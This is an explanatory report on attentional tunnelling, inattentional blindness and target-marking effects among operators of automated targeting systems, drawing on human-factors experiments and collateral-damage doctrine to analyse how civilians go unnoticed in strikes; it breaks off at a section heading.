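# Attentional tunnelling in operators of automated targeting systems and harm to civilians

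## What is attentional tunnelling, and what does an operator of an automated targeting system do?

Attentional tunnelling means keeping attention on one source of information, one explanation or one task for longer than is wise, given what may be happening elsewhere. Researchers developed the idea mainly in aviation, to explain how competent crews could miss a warning or another aircraft while they dealt with something else. The idea also applies to people who choose, approve or supervise targets with the help of software, because they may fail to notice a civilian.

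In an invented but ordinary case, a drone operator is watching a pickup truck on a screen. Software keeps a box around the truck as it drives along a village road. An analyst has identified the driver as a fighter and a commander has approved the strike, so the operator's job is to hold the camera on the truck and wait for a clear stretch of road. The truck slows at a junction. A pedestrian enters at the bottom of the picture and walks towards the road. The pedestrian is a few dozen pixels tall and nothing on the display marks them, and for the next eight seconds the operator looks at the box.

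*Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) gives the standard definition. A person tunnels by attending to a channel of information, a diagnostic hypothesis or a task goal "for a duration that is longer than optimal", given the expected consequences of neglecting other things. In the village, the channel is the boxed truck, the hypothesis is that its driver is the wanted man, and the goal is to fire before the truck reaches the next houses. An operator can tunnel on all three at once. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) recounts the textbook accident, the 1972 crash of Eastern Airlines flight 401, whose crew worked on a landing-gear problem and ignored audible warnings about their descent.

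Expected cost is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose pedestrians appear in one strike out of fifty. An operator who never glances at the edges of the picture loses nothing by it in the other forty-nine, but is still tunnelling, because a glance takes half a second and skipping it may kill someone in the fiftieth. In the last moments of guiding a missile, however, staring at the target may be exactly right. The definition therefore depends on a judgement about the best division of attention, and hindsight easily biases that judgement after an accident.

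Experimenters avoid this difficulty by using a fixed rule. In *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy*, Grivel, Berthelot and colleagues (2024) had volunteers handle several tasks in a cockpit-like simulator. They counted an episode of tunnelling whenever a participant missed an alarm and ignored every secondary task for more than twenty seconds. The fifteen participants with usable data had fifteen episodes in total, and about half had at least one. The twenty-second threshold is coarse for studying strikes, because a short-range missile can arrive in less time.

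### What tunnelling is not

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but plainly visible because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people count basketball passes in a video, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the game. Researchers do not clearly separate inattentional blindness from tunnelling. Begault and colleagues call the two related, while Grivel and colleagues treat inattentional blindness as a variant of tunnelling. The distinction is useful because tunnelling is about how a person distributes attention over time, whereas inattentional blindness is about missing one object. Someone can tunnel on a truck for a minute and miss nothing because the road is otherwise empty. Volunteers who miss the gorilla are not tunnelling, since they are dividing their attention as the experimenter asked.

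Under a strict definition, many failures to notice civilians would not count as inattentional blindness. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, hold that a true test needs an entirely unexpected object and a main task that people can complete without detecting it. If people know that something might appear, they reserve some attention for it, and missing it is a failure of divided attention. A crew with orders to watch for passers-by expects them, at least in principle. The same doubt applies to the closest aviation parallel, a study by Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, working with NASA's Langley Research Center. Sixty non-pilots flew simulated landings in which something intruded on the runway, and 42 of them failed to notice the first intrusion. The team calls these misses inattentional blindness, although an obstacle on the runway bears directly on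 landing.

The label may matter for prevention. Hults and colleagues report that tests of attention and working memory predict how well people divide their attention, whereas a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little sign that such tests predict who will notice something unexpected. An armed force might therefore be able to use these tests to select operators who are good at spotting passers-by they have orders to look for, but it has less reason to expect the same operators to notice something nobody anticipated.

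Loss of situation awareness is a broader idea than attentional tunnelling. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, sets out the usual three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The operator who never sees the pedestrian fails at perception, while one who sees the pedestrian but doesn't work out that the pedestrian, truck and missile will reach the junction together fails at projection. Tunnelling can cause either failure, as can fatigue, a bad handover or a confusing display. Puscas partly blames a poorly designed display for the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's controllers had the aircraft on their screens but misread what it was doing.

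Finally, a narrow field of view is a property of the sensor. A camera zoomed in on a truck may show only twenty metres of road, and even a careful operator cannot see a child standing beyond that. The remedy is a second view. In Just Security, an online forum on law and security, writers with military experience describe how a force can assign one drone to deliver the weapon and another to scan the surrounding area for people passing through. Attention can also affect the field of view, because whoever controls the zoom can narrow the picture to focus on the target. In the village scene, the pedestrian is inside the picture, so the field of view is not the problem.

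### From detection to damage assessment

The truck appeared on that screen at the end of a long process. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, divides such a process into six stages and follows one fictional attack through them. Airwars writes that advanced militaries already use the technology depicted, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

In the story, algorithms scan satellite images for changes and in a month flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. In the surveillance stage, software logs every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text, which a translation program renders as "launching soon". The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. In the identification stage, the system matches the SIM card to a 30-year-old called Christo,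 and a scoring program rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, the threshold for classing him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. Commanders sign off and send a drone, whose software identifies trucks, then crates, then four people it classes as military-aged males by their size and gait. The analyst urges a strike before the convoy leaves.

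Once a target is selected, someone has to choose a weapon and an aimpoint, estimate the harm to civilians, obtain approval, release the weapon and, if it can still be steered, guide it until it hits. The last step is damage assessment, in which analysts study drone footage or satellite images to judge what the weapon destroyed and whom it hurt.

Before an attack, US forces require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target. According to an article in Just Security, a unit must then keep an unbroken "chain of custody" up to the moment of attack, and if a drone loses the person it is following, the identification has to start again. This rule protects civilians from attack by mistake, but it also gives operators a good reason to stare at the target, because they may have to repeat the identification if they look away.

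### What the machine does and what the person does

In target cueing, aided target recognition (AiTR) software searches the sensor image for shapes that resemble possible targets and marks them with a box or an arrow. A box around a truck gives no information about the ground next to the truck. The operator decides what the object is, looks at what surrounds it, and chooses whether to fire.

An AI decision-support system covers far more of the sequence. It combines phone records, images and other data to propose or rank targets, and in Airwars' story it also translates, scores and writes the report. It may also estimate civilian harm. Puscas describes an operator entering coordinates and receiving an assessment of collateral damage. The person is left to read a case and accept or reject it, with a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking.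 An analyst working from a file also has no view of a street, so cannot see a pedestrian enter at its edge.

People using a weapon that selects targets after launch decide beforehand what type of object it may attack, where and for how long. The weapon then searches, compares what its sensors detect with that description, and attacks if they match. According to Puscas, software that detects and labels a target but leaves the decision to a person does not in itself make a weapon autonomous.

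Writers on human control usually distinguish three grades. A person may have to approve each attack before it happens. A person may supervise with a veto, so that the attack goes ahead unless someone stops it. Or people may set limits beforehand on target types, area and duration, and leave the individual attacks to the machine. The grade depends on how a force sets up a system as much as on the hardware. For example, the same air-defence battery can wait for approval of each shot on a quiet day and fire unless stopped during a mass attack.

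The pedestrian at the junction has a different chance of being spared under each grade of control. Under individual approval, the operator can notice the pedestrian at any time before release and not fire. Under a veto, the operator must notice, understand and act before the system does. Puscas adds that this requires an interface that lets a person observe the system, predict its behaviour and redirect it. Where limits set beforehand are the only control, nobody may be watching the road. Any attention to the pedestrian then came hours earlier, from a planner who considered whether people walk there at that time of day.

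### Estimating harm before a strike

Armed forces do not leave civilians entirely to the operator's eye. US forces, whose method NATO has also used in combat, follow a written procedure for estimating collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) reduces it to five questions:

1. Can I positively identify the object?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
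3. Could another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many people will the attack injure or kill?
5. Is that excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The arithmetic rests on a circle. Analysts look up a "collateral effects radius" for the weapon, draw it around the aimpoint or the outline of the target, and check what lies inside. The radius takes in the reach of the warhead's main effects and the weapon's total error, which combines two others as

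total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²),

where each term is the distance within which 90 per cent of cases fall. A delivery error of 3 metres and a location error of 4 metres make a total of 5.

The revised edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), divides this check into up to five levels. If the circle holds no civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level, which shrinks the circle by restricting how the force may attack, for instance with a precision-guided bomb or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside the building. For the first three levels, "low" means a less than 10 per cent chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing at the edge of the circle in summer-weight uniform. At the fourth,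 it means structural damage of under 1 per cent to neighbouring buildings. The fifth level estimates the number of casualties. For a moving target such as the truck, the estimate depends on the distance to the nearest civilian object when the weapon detonates, so the analyst has to allow for flight time and for where the driver may turn.

Both editions state that the method does not account for civilians passing through whose presence nobody could predict with reasonable certainty, such as people in cars on the road or walking down the street. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell forces to study patterns of life around a target and to time attacks around gatherings of civilians where possible. But a strike can correctly receive a "low" estimate when a pedestrian is about to step into the circle, and that person's safety then depends on somebody looking at the screen.

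The estimate is also only advice. In France, CICDE (2014), the joint centre for military doctrine, describes its version as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2009 against using an estimate as the sole reason to delay fire on a time-sensitive target. But the estimate does determine who may approve a strike. US rules of engagement used to contain a casualty cut-off value. In an example from Just Security, an estimate of two civilian deaths might send the decision up to a one-star commander. US doctrine has since dropped the term, though authority to approve still depends on how many civilian casualties the rules allow. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected in Defense Daily, a trade publication, that without such a value commanders are not forced to discuss what is acceptable. The Department of Defense maintains that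 its estimation process is rigorous.

### Four ways in which civilians come to harm

Small changes to the village scene produce four different failures, and they call for different remedies.

- Nobody noticed them. The pedestrian was on the screen, and the operator was looking at the truck.
- Someone noticed them and misidentified them. The operator saw the pedestrian and took them for a fighter on the way to meet the driver, or the truck itself belonged to a farmer.
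- The data left them out. The pedestrian was outside the camera's view, or a family had moved into a roadside building after the last survey. The 2009 US rules allowed analysts to work from imagery up to 90 days old, and up to 180 days if nothing suggested a change.
- Commanders knew about them and accepted their deaths. The estimate gave a number, and someone with the authority to do so approved it.

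Only the case of the unnoticed pedestrian is clearly a failure of attention. Closer attention would not have helped the family in the building, and where a commander has accepted the deaths, the system has worked as its users intended. Misidentification may come from a bad translation or a faulty score, as in Airwars' story, but it may also involve tunnelling. Wickens's definition covers fixation on a hypothesis as well as on a screen, and an operator who has decided that someone is a fighter may stop looking for signs that he is a farmer.

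It is much harder to say how often each failure occurs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2009 that recent reports from operations attributed most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets. They gave no figures, and the statement reflects American wars of that decade. It also counts misidentification as collateral damage, though the two are better kept separate. It may understate how often civilians go unnoticed, since a crew that never saw a pedestrian has nothing to report. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that most civilians killed in such strikes die because an operator's attention was fixed on something else.

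## Why does attention narrow on the target when work is fast?

In the village scene, the operator kept looking at the box while a pedestrian walked into the picture. Several things could cause this. People can take in only so much at once, and stress may reduce that amount further. Haste cuts a search short. Expectations and orders also lead people to look at some parts of a picture and away from others. Except for haste, these causes can also operate when work is slow, though fast work may make them worse.

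### Limited capacity

Psychologists generally assume that tasks compete for a limited supply of attention. Nilli Lavie's load theory, which Begault and colleagues summarise, adds that the kind of work matters. An easy visual task leaves some attention for whatever else is in view, but one that is hard to see uses all of it, so other things go unnoticed. Holding information in memory, by contrast, makes people more distractible. On this theory, an operator straining to tell whether a blurred shape is carrying a rifle is more likely to miss a pedestrian than one who is busy memorising a grid reference.

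A demanding visual task can also leave less attention for hearing. Macdonald and Lavie found that people missed an unexpected sound more often when their visual task was demanding, and Raveh and Lavie found a similar effect even when people expected the sound. A crew member might miss a colleague's spoken warning about a pedestrian for the same reason, though a warning means more to a crew than a laboratory sound does.

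In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) tested whether aiming at a target draws attention away from flying. Eighteen military pilots in a fighter simulator had to keep the wings level while turning their heads to hold a moving cross inside a circle, as they would with a helmet display. The circle was 1.5 degrees wide in some runs, which is typical of weapon aiming, and an easy 30 degrees in others. The remaining runs had no aiming task.

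The researchers counted roll-reversal errors, in which a pilot moves the stick the wrong way and makes the tilt worse. Pilots averaged 2.8 errors per minute-long phase when not aiming, 3.9 with the large circle and 4.9 with the small one. In one phase of each run, the aircraft began to roll steadily to one side. In that phase, 33 per cent of pilots made at least one error when not aiming, 61 per cent with the large circle and 78 per cent with the small one. Pilots made more errors with the large circle than when not aiming, even though they kept the cross inside it practically all the time. Adding visual clutter made no measurable difference.

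These were experienced military aircrew, and their task resembles that of a drone's sensor operator, who also has to keep a moving object in a marked spot. But in simulated cloud with no outside scene, they neglected a horizon line they knew they had to watch, not a person they had no reason to expect. Van der Burg and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may also reflect confusion, since the head and the stick often had to move in opposite directions. The result applies poorly to a desk analyst, who has no aim to hold.

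### Stress and arousal

The classic account of tunnel vision under stress is the cue-utilisation hypothesis, from Easterbrook's *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior* (1959). A cue is any piece of information that guides what someone does. According to the hypothesis, strong emotion "acts consistently to reduce the range of cues that an organism uses" (quoted in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*). This improves performance when a task needs only a few cues, because the ones that drop out are distractions, but harms it when the task needs many.

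An operator can follow a truck using few cues but needs many to judge whether it is safe to fire at it. If Easterbrook was right, stress could improve the operator's tracking while impairing the decision to fire, and a crew that was tracking well would have little sign that its judgment had suffered.

One objection is that the narrowing may be caused by threat. Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, point out that most readers take the cause to be arousal, meaning general alertness and bodily activation, but Easterbrook himself wrote of a drive or motivation to withdraw. They discuss an experiment with emotional pictures, from which van Steenbergen and colleagues concluded that threat narrows attention and arousal as such does not. The crew of an air-defence battery under attack have a strong motive to withdraw. A drone crew on another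 continent may be tense, but nothing on the screen can hurt them, and an analyst at a desk is usually safer still. If threat is the cause, Easterbrook's hypothesis may explain little about people who attack from a distance.

Researchers also disagree about what people stop noticing as attention narrows. In Mather and Sutherland's theory of arousal-biased competition, arousal strengthens whatever already stands out or has priority, and weakens the rest. In *Evidence for Arousal-Biased Competition in Perceptual Learning*, people searched for one tilted line among many. When the line differed sharply from its neighbours, they identified its tilt more precisely in a session designed to arouse them. The theory predicts the reverse for a line that barely stands out. Both accounts predict that an aroused operator will miss a small, unmarked pedestrian beside a boxed truck. Their predictions may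 differ for somebody in bright clothing who starts to run, since arousal could make that person easier to notice under Mather and Sutherland's theory.

Calmer operators do not always notice more. The review *The effect of emotional arousal on visual attentional performance* describes Daniel Kahneman's theory of limited capacity, in which the amount of attention available rises with arousal, up to a point. A bored crew late in a quiet shift may therefore notice less than a mildly tense one.

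### Time pressure

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, isolated the effect of haste. They asked 45 novices to look for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags by moving a small window across each image. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other five. When a bag contained a weapon, the ten-second group answered correctly 94.3 per cent of the time and the five-second group 83.9 per cent.

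The researchers also put 70 per cent of the weapons in the same quarter of the image, so that people would learn to expect them there. Location made no difference to accuracy when people had ten seconds, but when they had five, accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower for weapons in the other three quarters. Time pressure reduced accuracy most where people did not expect weapons, which is the closest this evidence comes to showing that fast work narrows attention.

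Hurried participants also stopped searching sooner when a bag contained no weapon, having uncovered less of the picture. Deciding that a street is clear of civilians is the same kind of judgement, because the operator has to look everywhere people might be. Confirming that a truck is present can take only a glance, so time pressure is likely to weaken the check for civilians more than the check on the target.

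The experiment's participants had no screening experience. They viewed still images, so their task was closer to that of an analyst reviewing satellite pictures than to that of a crew watching live video. The results may also overstate how much people failed to see, because Rieger and colleagues counted a late answer as "no weapon", and some participants in the five-second group may have run out of time. The experiment did not measure how long operators in current wars have for each target, which depends partly on how many targets the software produces.

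### Expectation and relevance

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a simulated luggage search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the bags contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. An operator who has watched dozens of strikes on empty roads is in a similar position when a pedestrian appears.

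Pilots show a similar pattern. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies of abnormal events, such as an aircraft straying onto the runway. On average, pilots missed 32 per cent of these events. When the event was outside the window, they missed 50 per cent if it was the first of its kind and 23 per cent if an earlier surprise had put them on their guard. Expectation may not explain the whole difference, because more of the first-surprise studies used a display that shows the flight path as a tunnel, and pilots with that display missed more outside events. For events on the instrument panel, pilots missed 41 per cent whether or not there had been an earlier surprise.

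Attention depends on orders as well as experience. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, tested 84 infantry personnel on active duty overseas, who monitored security cameras as part of their work, and 87 students and staff at a British university. Each person watched footage of an alley and described anything threatening aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground. A group of people in the alley quarrelled, appeared to sell drugs and stole a bicycle. Behind them, a woman walked into view for nine seconds and looked straight into the camera. Depending on the version, she either put down a suspicious parcel or wore a pirate costume with an eye patch and parrot. In a pilot test, all 20 people told to look for her found her.

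Of the 171 participants, 66 per cent failed to report the figure afterwards. The miss rate was 79 per cent when the figure was a pirate, who was irrelevant to security, and 55 per cent when it was a woman with a parcel, who was relevant.

| Share who missed the woman | Infantry | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| With a parcel (relevant) | 61% | 50% |
| Dressed as a pirate (irrelevant) | 76% | 81% |

The differences between soldiers and civilians were not statistically significant, and soldiers with more than ten years' experience did no better than the others. Watching for 43 minutes instead of two made no significant difference either, which suggests that fatigue was not the cause.

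The size of the effect depends on the scoring. Participants counted as having noticed the woman only if they described her correctly, so a report of a "man with a saxophone" was scored as a miss. When Näsholm and colleagues accepted any mention of a figure in the background, the miss rate fell to 39 per cent. In the live commentary it was 80 per cent under the strict rule, perhaps because it is hard to describe a theft and a pirate at the same time. In targeting, an operator who noticed a person but got the details wrong could misidentify a civilian.

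Instructions determine what is relevant to an operator, so an order to look for fighters makes civilians irrelevant to the task. This is an inference, since nobody in the experiment was choosing whom to attack, and a pirate is absurd as well as irrelevant, while civilians in a village are ordinary. The woman with the parcel also bent down to place it, and the extra movement may have helped people notice her. Still, an instruction to watch for civilians may not be enough, because more than half of the participants missed the parcel even though it was the sort of thing they were supposed to report.

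The infantry results are a good reason to doubt that general military experience protects a drone crew. The soldiers averaged about 250 hours of monitoring experience, but they were watching an unfamiliar place. Specialised skill may help a little. In an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, which Näsholm and colleagues describe, 83 per cent of experienced radiologists and all of the novices failed to report an image of a gorilla in a set of chest scans.

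### The SEEV model

Wickens and several collaborators combined these influences in a model of where people look. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. The formula has appeared in more than one form. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, who built the model into a NASA simulation of aircrew, add the terms:

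P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability that someone attends to an area of interest, such as an instrument or part of a screen. The capital letters describe the area, and the small letters are weights.

- Salience (S) is how strongly an event there stands out, for instance by flashing or moving.
- Effort (EF) is the cost of moving the eyes there. Gore and colleagues divide the angle by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1.
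- Expectancy (EX) is how often something changes there.
- Value (V) is the importance of each task multiplied by the area's relevance to that task, summed over all tasks.

Suppose an operator's screen shows two areas of interest, a moving truck with a box around it and a doorway where a woman is standing. Nobody expects her. The numbers in this example are invented, and every weight is 1. The operator must follow the truck (importance 0.8) and watch for bystanders (importance 0.2). The truck is relevant only to the first task and the doorway only to the second, so their values are 0.8 and 0.2. The doorway is 9 degrees from the truck, so the effort of looking from one to the other is 0.1.

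| | Truck | Doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Effort | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expectancy | 1.0 | 0 |
| Value | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| S − EF + EX + V | 2.7 | 0.2 |

Dividing each total by the sum of the two converts the scores to probabilities, giving the truck 93 per cent of the operator's glances and the doorway 7 per cent. In an extension of the model that predicts what people notice, Wickens and colleagues assume two glances a second and count an event as missed if the eyes do not reach it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 glances. If each glance is independent of the last, the chance that none lands on the doorway is 0.93¹⁵, or about one in three.

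If a briefing mentions that a family lives in the house, the doorway's expectancy rises to 0.33, which is "low" on the scale of Gore and colleagues. This raises the doorway's score to 0.53 and its share of glances to about 16 per cent. The chance that the operator never looks at it drops to about 7 per cent. The woman is no easier to see, but the operator now has a reason to check the doorway. Much of the truck's score comes from its salience, and experiments on target cueing test how much a machine-drawn box actually pulls attention from its surroundings.

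Cassavaugh, Bos and colleagues, in *Assessment of the SEEV Model to Predict Attention Allocation at Intersections*, give a different formula, which multiplies most of the terms:

P(AOI) = S × Ex × (R × P) − Ef

Here R × P, relevance times priority, stands for value. In this version, an expectancy of zero cancels value, so the doorway scores −0.1 and the operator never looks at it, however much importance commanders attach to protecting bystanders. In the additive version, that importance leads the operator to glance at the doorway a few times even when nobody expects anyone there. The choice of formula therefore affects whether, in the model, orders to protect civilians can make up for not expecting them. Wickens and colleagues describe the terms as additive, so the worked example adds them.

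Neither formula can predict what a real crew would do. According to Wickens and colleagues, SEEV accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in how long pilots looked at different areas in studies of light aircraft, but those areas were mostly large and fixed. Cassavaugh and colleagues tracked the eyes of eight experienced drivers in a simulator. The model explained 75 per cent of the variation when they divided the view into the road ahead, the dashboard and everything else, but about 3 per cent, no better than random values, when they applied it to individual vehicles, signs and traffic lights at junctions. The test was small, included no hazards and left salience and effort out of the calculation. Even so, a doorway in a street is more like a road sign than a dashboard, so the one-in-three figure illustrates how the influences might combine and is not an estimate of risk.

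### Changes during an interruption

Fast work also means switching between tasks, and people often miss a change that coincides with an interruption. Psychologists call this change blindness. In *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, Durlach and Chen (2003) studied it on a digital map that the US Army used in the field, with coloured icons for friendly, enemy and neutral units. Their participants were 18 university students who had never used the system, and the map showed at most one icon besides the user's own.

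When nothing interrupted them, the students noticed every icon that appeared or disappeared. Sometimes they also had to do a short task on the same screen, such as sending a text message. They noticed only about half of the changes in an icon's position, colour or type that happened during that task or just as its last window closed.

Busier displays make changes harder to notice, even without an interruption. In *Detection Of Icon Appearance And Disappearance On A Digital Situation Awareness Display*, Durlach, Kring and Bowens (2008) found that when three changes happened at once, people detected all three only 37 per cent of the time. They detected a single change 79.6 per cent of the time when it occurred alone and 69.3 per cent when two others accompanied it. In another experiment, *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, participants watched a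 combat display with eight objects and had to pick out the one that had changed. They needed two or more attempts on nearly a third of trials, and on 15 per cent of trials they did no better than someone guessing at random after three wrong choices.

These results apply most directly to analysts and commanders who work from a map. An analyst who stops to write a message may not notice that an icon has changed from enemy to neutral. Unlike the students, trained staff would know which changes matter, but they would also have far more icons to watch. Civilians pose a more basic problem, because a family in a house usually has no icon and its arrival changes nothing on the map. Drone crews, by contrast, can see people on live video. If a pedestrian walks into the picture while the crew are looking away to read a message, the crew miss the arrival but may still notice the pedestrian moving when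 they look back.

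## Does marking a target by machine make people miss what is next to it?

A box around a truck helps an operator find the truck. It may also make the operator more likely to miss a pedestrian beside the truck, since the SEEV model predicts that people look less at other areas when one area stands out. The best-known experiment found a large effect. Later experiments found a weaker effect or none, and part of the original result may have another cause.

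Similar worries arose earlier about head-up displays, which project flight information onto a transparent screen so that pilots can read it without looking down. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) recounts an early NASA test in which an aircraft unexpectedly taxied onto the runway. Pilots responded more slowly when they used a head-up display than when they used ordinary instruments, and two of the eight never noticed the aircraft. The two displays also differed in layout, so Wickens and Long repeated the test with identical symbols in both positions, and pilots were again slower with the head-up version. Unlike a target marker, however, those symbols gave flight data and did not direct the pilot where to look.

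### The 1998 experiment

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested target markers directly, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory. Eight of their sixteen participants were Army personnel and eight were civilian students or staff at the University of Illinois. Each played a scout, sitting in a small room with hilly terrain displayed on its walls. Special glasses laid symbols over the scene, as a helmet display would.

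On most trials the terrain hid a single target, which was a tank, a soldier or a land mine. Participants pressed a button when they found it, identified tanks and soldiers as friend or enemy, and gave a compass bearing. The scene then went dark and the next trial began. While searching, they also had to watch a bar on the display and press another button whenever it grew past a line.

The display marked every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers. An arrow pointed towards the marked target and changed into a lock-on symbol when the target came into view. The display never marked a wrong object.

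On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier (about a fist and a half at arm's length). The display never marked the device. To help people find it, the researchers gave it more contrast with the background than the other targets had, told participants that finding it took precedence over finding anything else, and placed it where people would probably sweep their view across it on the way to the other target.

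Participants found about 98 per cent of the tanks and soldiers. They found the device 72 per cent of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier, but only 53 per cent of the time when it was near a marked tank. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.002). Army personnel and civilians showed the same pattern. Marking also helped participants find mines much faster, with no loss of accuracy.

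Even with no marker nearby, people missed more than a quarter of the devices, although the devices were conspicuous and people had been ordered to prioritize them. The devices' rarity probably explains much of this. But a device appeared twice in every block of twenty trials, so it was not a complete surprise. By the strict definition of Hults and colleagues, these misses are failures of divided attention, not inattentional blindness.

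The researchers also varied the position of the lock-on symbol, placing it on the target itself for half of the participants and at a fixed place on the display for the others. Participants who saw the symbol on the target found the device somewhat more often, although the difference was statistically significant only on trials with a soldier. If the symbol itself had captured attention, this group should have found the device less often. Knowing where the target was may have mattered more than having a symbol drawn around it.

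### Failing to see, or ending the search early

Yeh and colleagues concluded that the marker drew attention to the tank and away from the device. But participants could report only one object per trial, and reporting it ended the search. They found marked tanks quickly, so on those trials they had less time to notice the device, and some may have stopped looking before they came to it.

A simple model shows how much this could explain. Treat each trial as a race, in which a participant has a constant chance per second, d, of spotting the device and a constant chance per second, t, of spotting the ordinary target. Whichever they spot first ends the trial, so

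P(device first) = d / (d + t).

With a soldier nearby, this probability was 0.72, which makes d about 2.57 times t. With a tank, it was 0.53, which makes d about 1.13 times t. If d was the same in both cases, people must have spotted tanks at about 2.3 times the rate they spotted soldiers (2.57 / 1.13). A marker that made targets 2.3 times as quick to find could therefore have caused the whole rise in misses without narrowing anyone's attention.

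Markers can roughly halve search time. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022) had people look around a room for objects made of toy bricks. An accurate arrow shown in a headset cut the average search from 10.2 seconds to 4.9.

The race would also explain a puzzling result from 1998, that participants who found the device found it faster near a marked tank than near an unmarked soldier. If people usually find a marked tank and stop searching within a few seconds, they can find the device only if they do so quickly. Yeh and colleagues offered another explanation, that the arrow brought people's view to the right part of the terrain, where the device then stood out.

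The model is crude because it assumes that people reported a tank the moment they saw it, although their orders gave them a reason to look further. Yeh and colleagues also noted that participants sometimes failed to detect a target that their view passed over, which seems more like a failure to see. However, the equipment tracked their heads and not their eyes, so they may have been looking elsewhere.

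Tanks and soldiers differ in appearance as well as in whether the display marked them, so some of the difference may come from their appearance. The display marked only half of the mines, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison, but the device never appeared near a mine. The symbols may also have made the scene harder to see. Warden and colleagues attribute some of the missed objects in Yeh's series of experiments to "overlay clutter", in which imagery laid over a scene makes small things behind it harder to detect.

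How much the distinction matters for civilians depends on the operator's job. A tank gunner who fires as soon as the software marks an enemy vehicle may kill a bystander because he stopped searching too early, even if his attention never narrowed. The drone crew in the village example have already found their truck and may watch it for many minutes. They have plenty of time to notice a pedestrian, so stopping the search too early is a poor explanation if they miss one. If the 1998 result came mostly from people stopping their search early, it is a serious warning about the gunner but little evidence about the drone crew.

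Radiologists face a similar problem. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a US Army study, cites research in which conspicuous computer marks on medical images drew doctors' attention away from other important findings or led them to stop searching too soon, especially when what they were looking for was rare. Both effects could occur in the same person, and counting missed objects does not show which effect caused the misses.

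### Markers that are sometimes wrong

The markers in the 1998 study were always right, but real recognition software makes mistakes. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens compared markers that were always right with markers that were right 75 per cent of the time. Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets. Marking again helped people find the targets they expected and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the markers were less reliable. In a doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), Yeh likewise found that people detected more of the unexpected objects near a marked one when the marking was only partly reliable.

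A likely reason is that people who know a marker is often wrong have to compare the marked object with others nearby, and may come across the unexpected object while doing so. They would have no need to look elsewhere if they knew the marker was always right. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) suggests that people who trust a marker less may also spread their attention over a wider area. The race model makes the same prediction for a simpler reason, because checking keeps the unexpected object in view for longer.

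If this result holds for targeting, better recognition software could have operators looking around less, because they learn that its boxes are nearly always right. The effect depends on how reliable they believe the software is, so a crew could stop looking around after a long run of correct boxes, even if the software does badly in a new place.

Unreliable markers do not solve the problem, because people often follow the wrong ones. According to Warden, participants in the 2001 experiment accepted a wrongly marked object as the target 40 per cent of the time. If one marker in four were wrong, and each wrong marker were on the wrong object, people would at that rate choose a wrong object on one marked trial in ten. In a strike, fewer bystanders would go unnoticed, but some would be mistaken for the target.

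Realistic imagery may also affect how much people rely on markers, though the evidence conflicts. Yeh and Wickens found that people relied more on reliable markers when the terrain was more realistic. In a dissertation, Yeh found no direct effect of realism on trust, and attributed the differences to targets being harder to see in the realistic scenes.

### Warden's experiments

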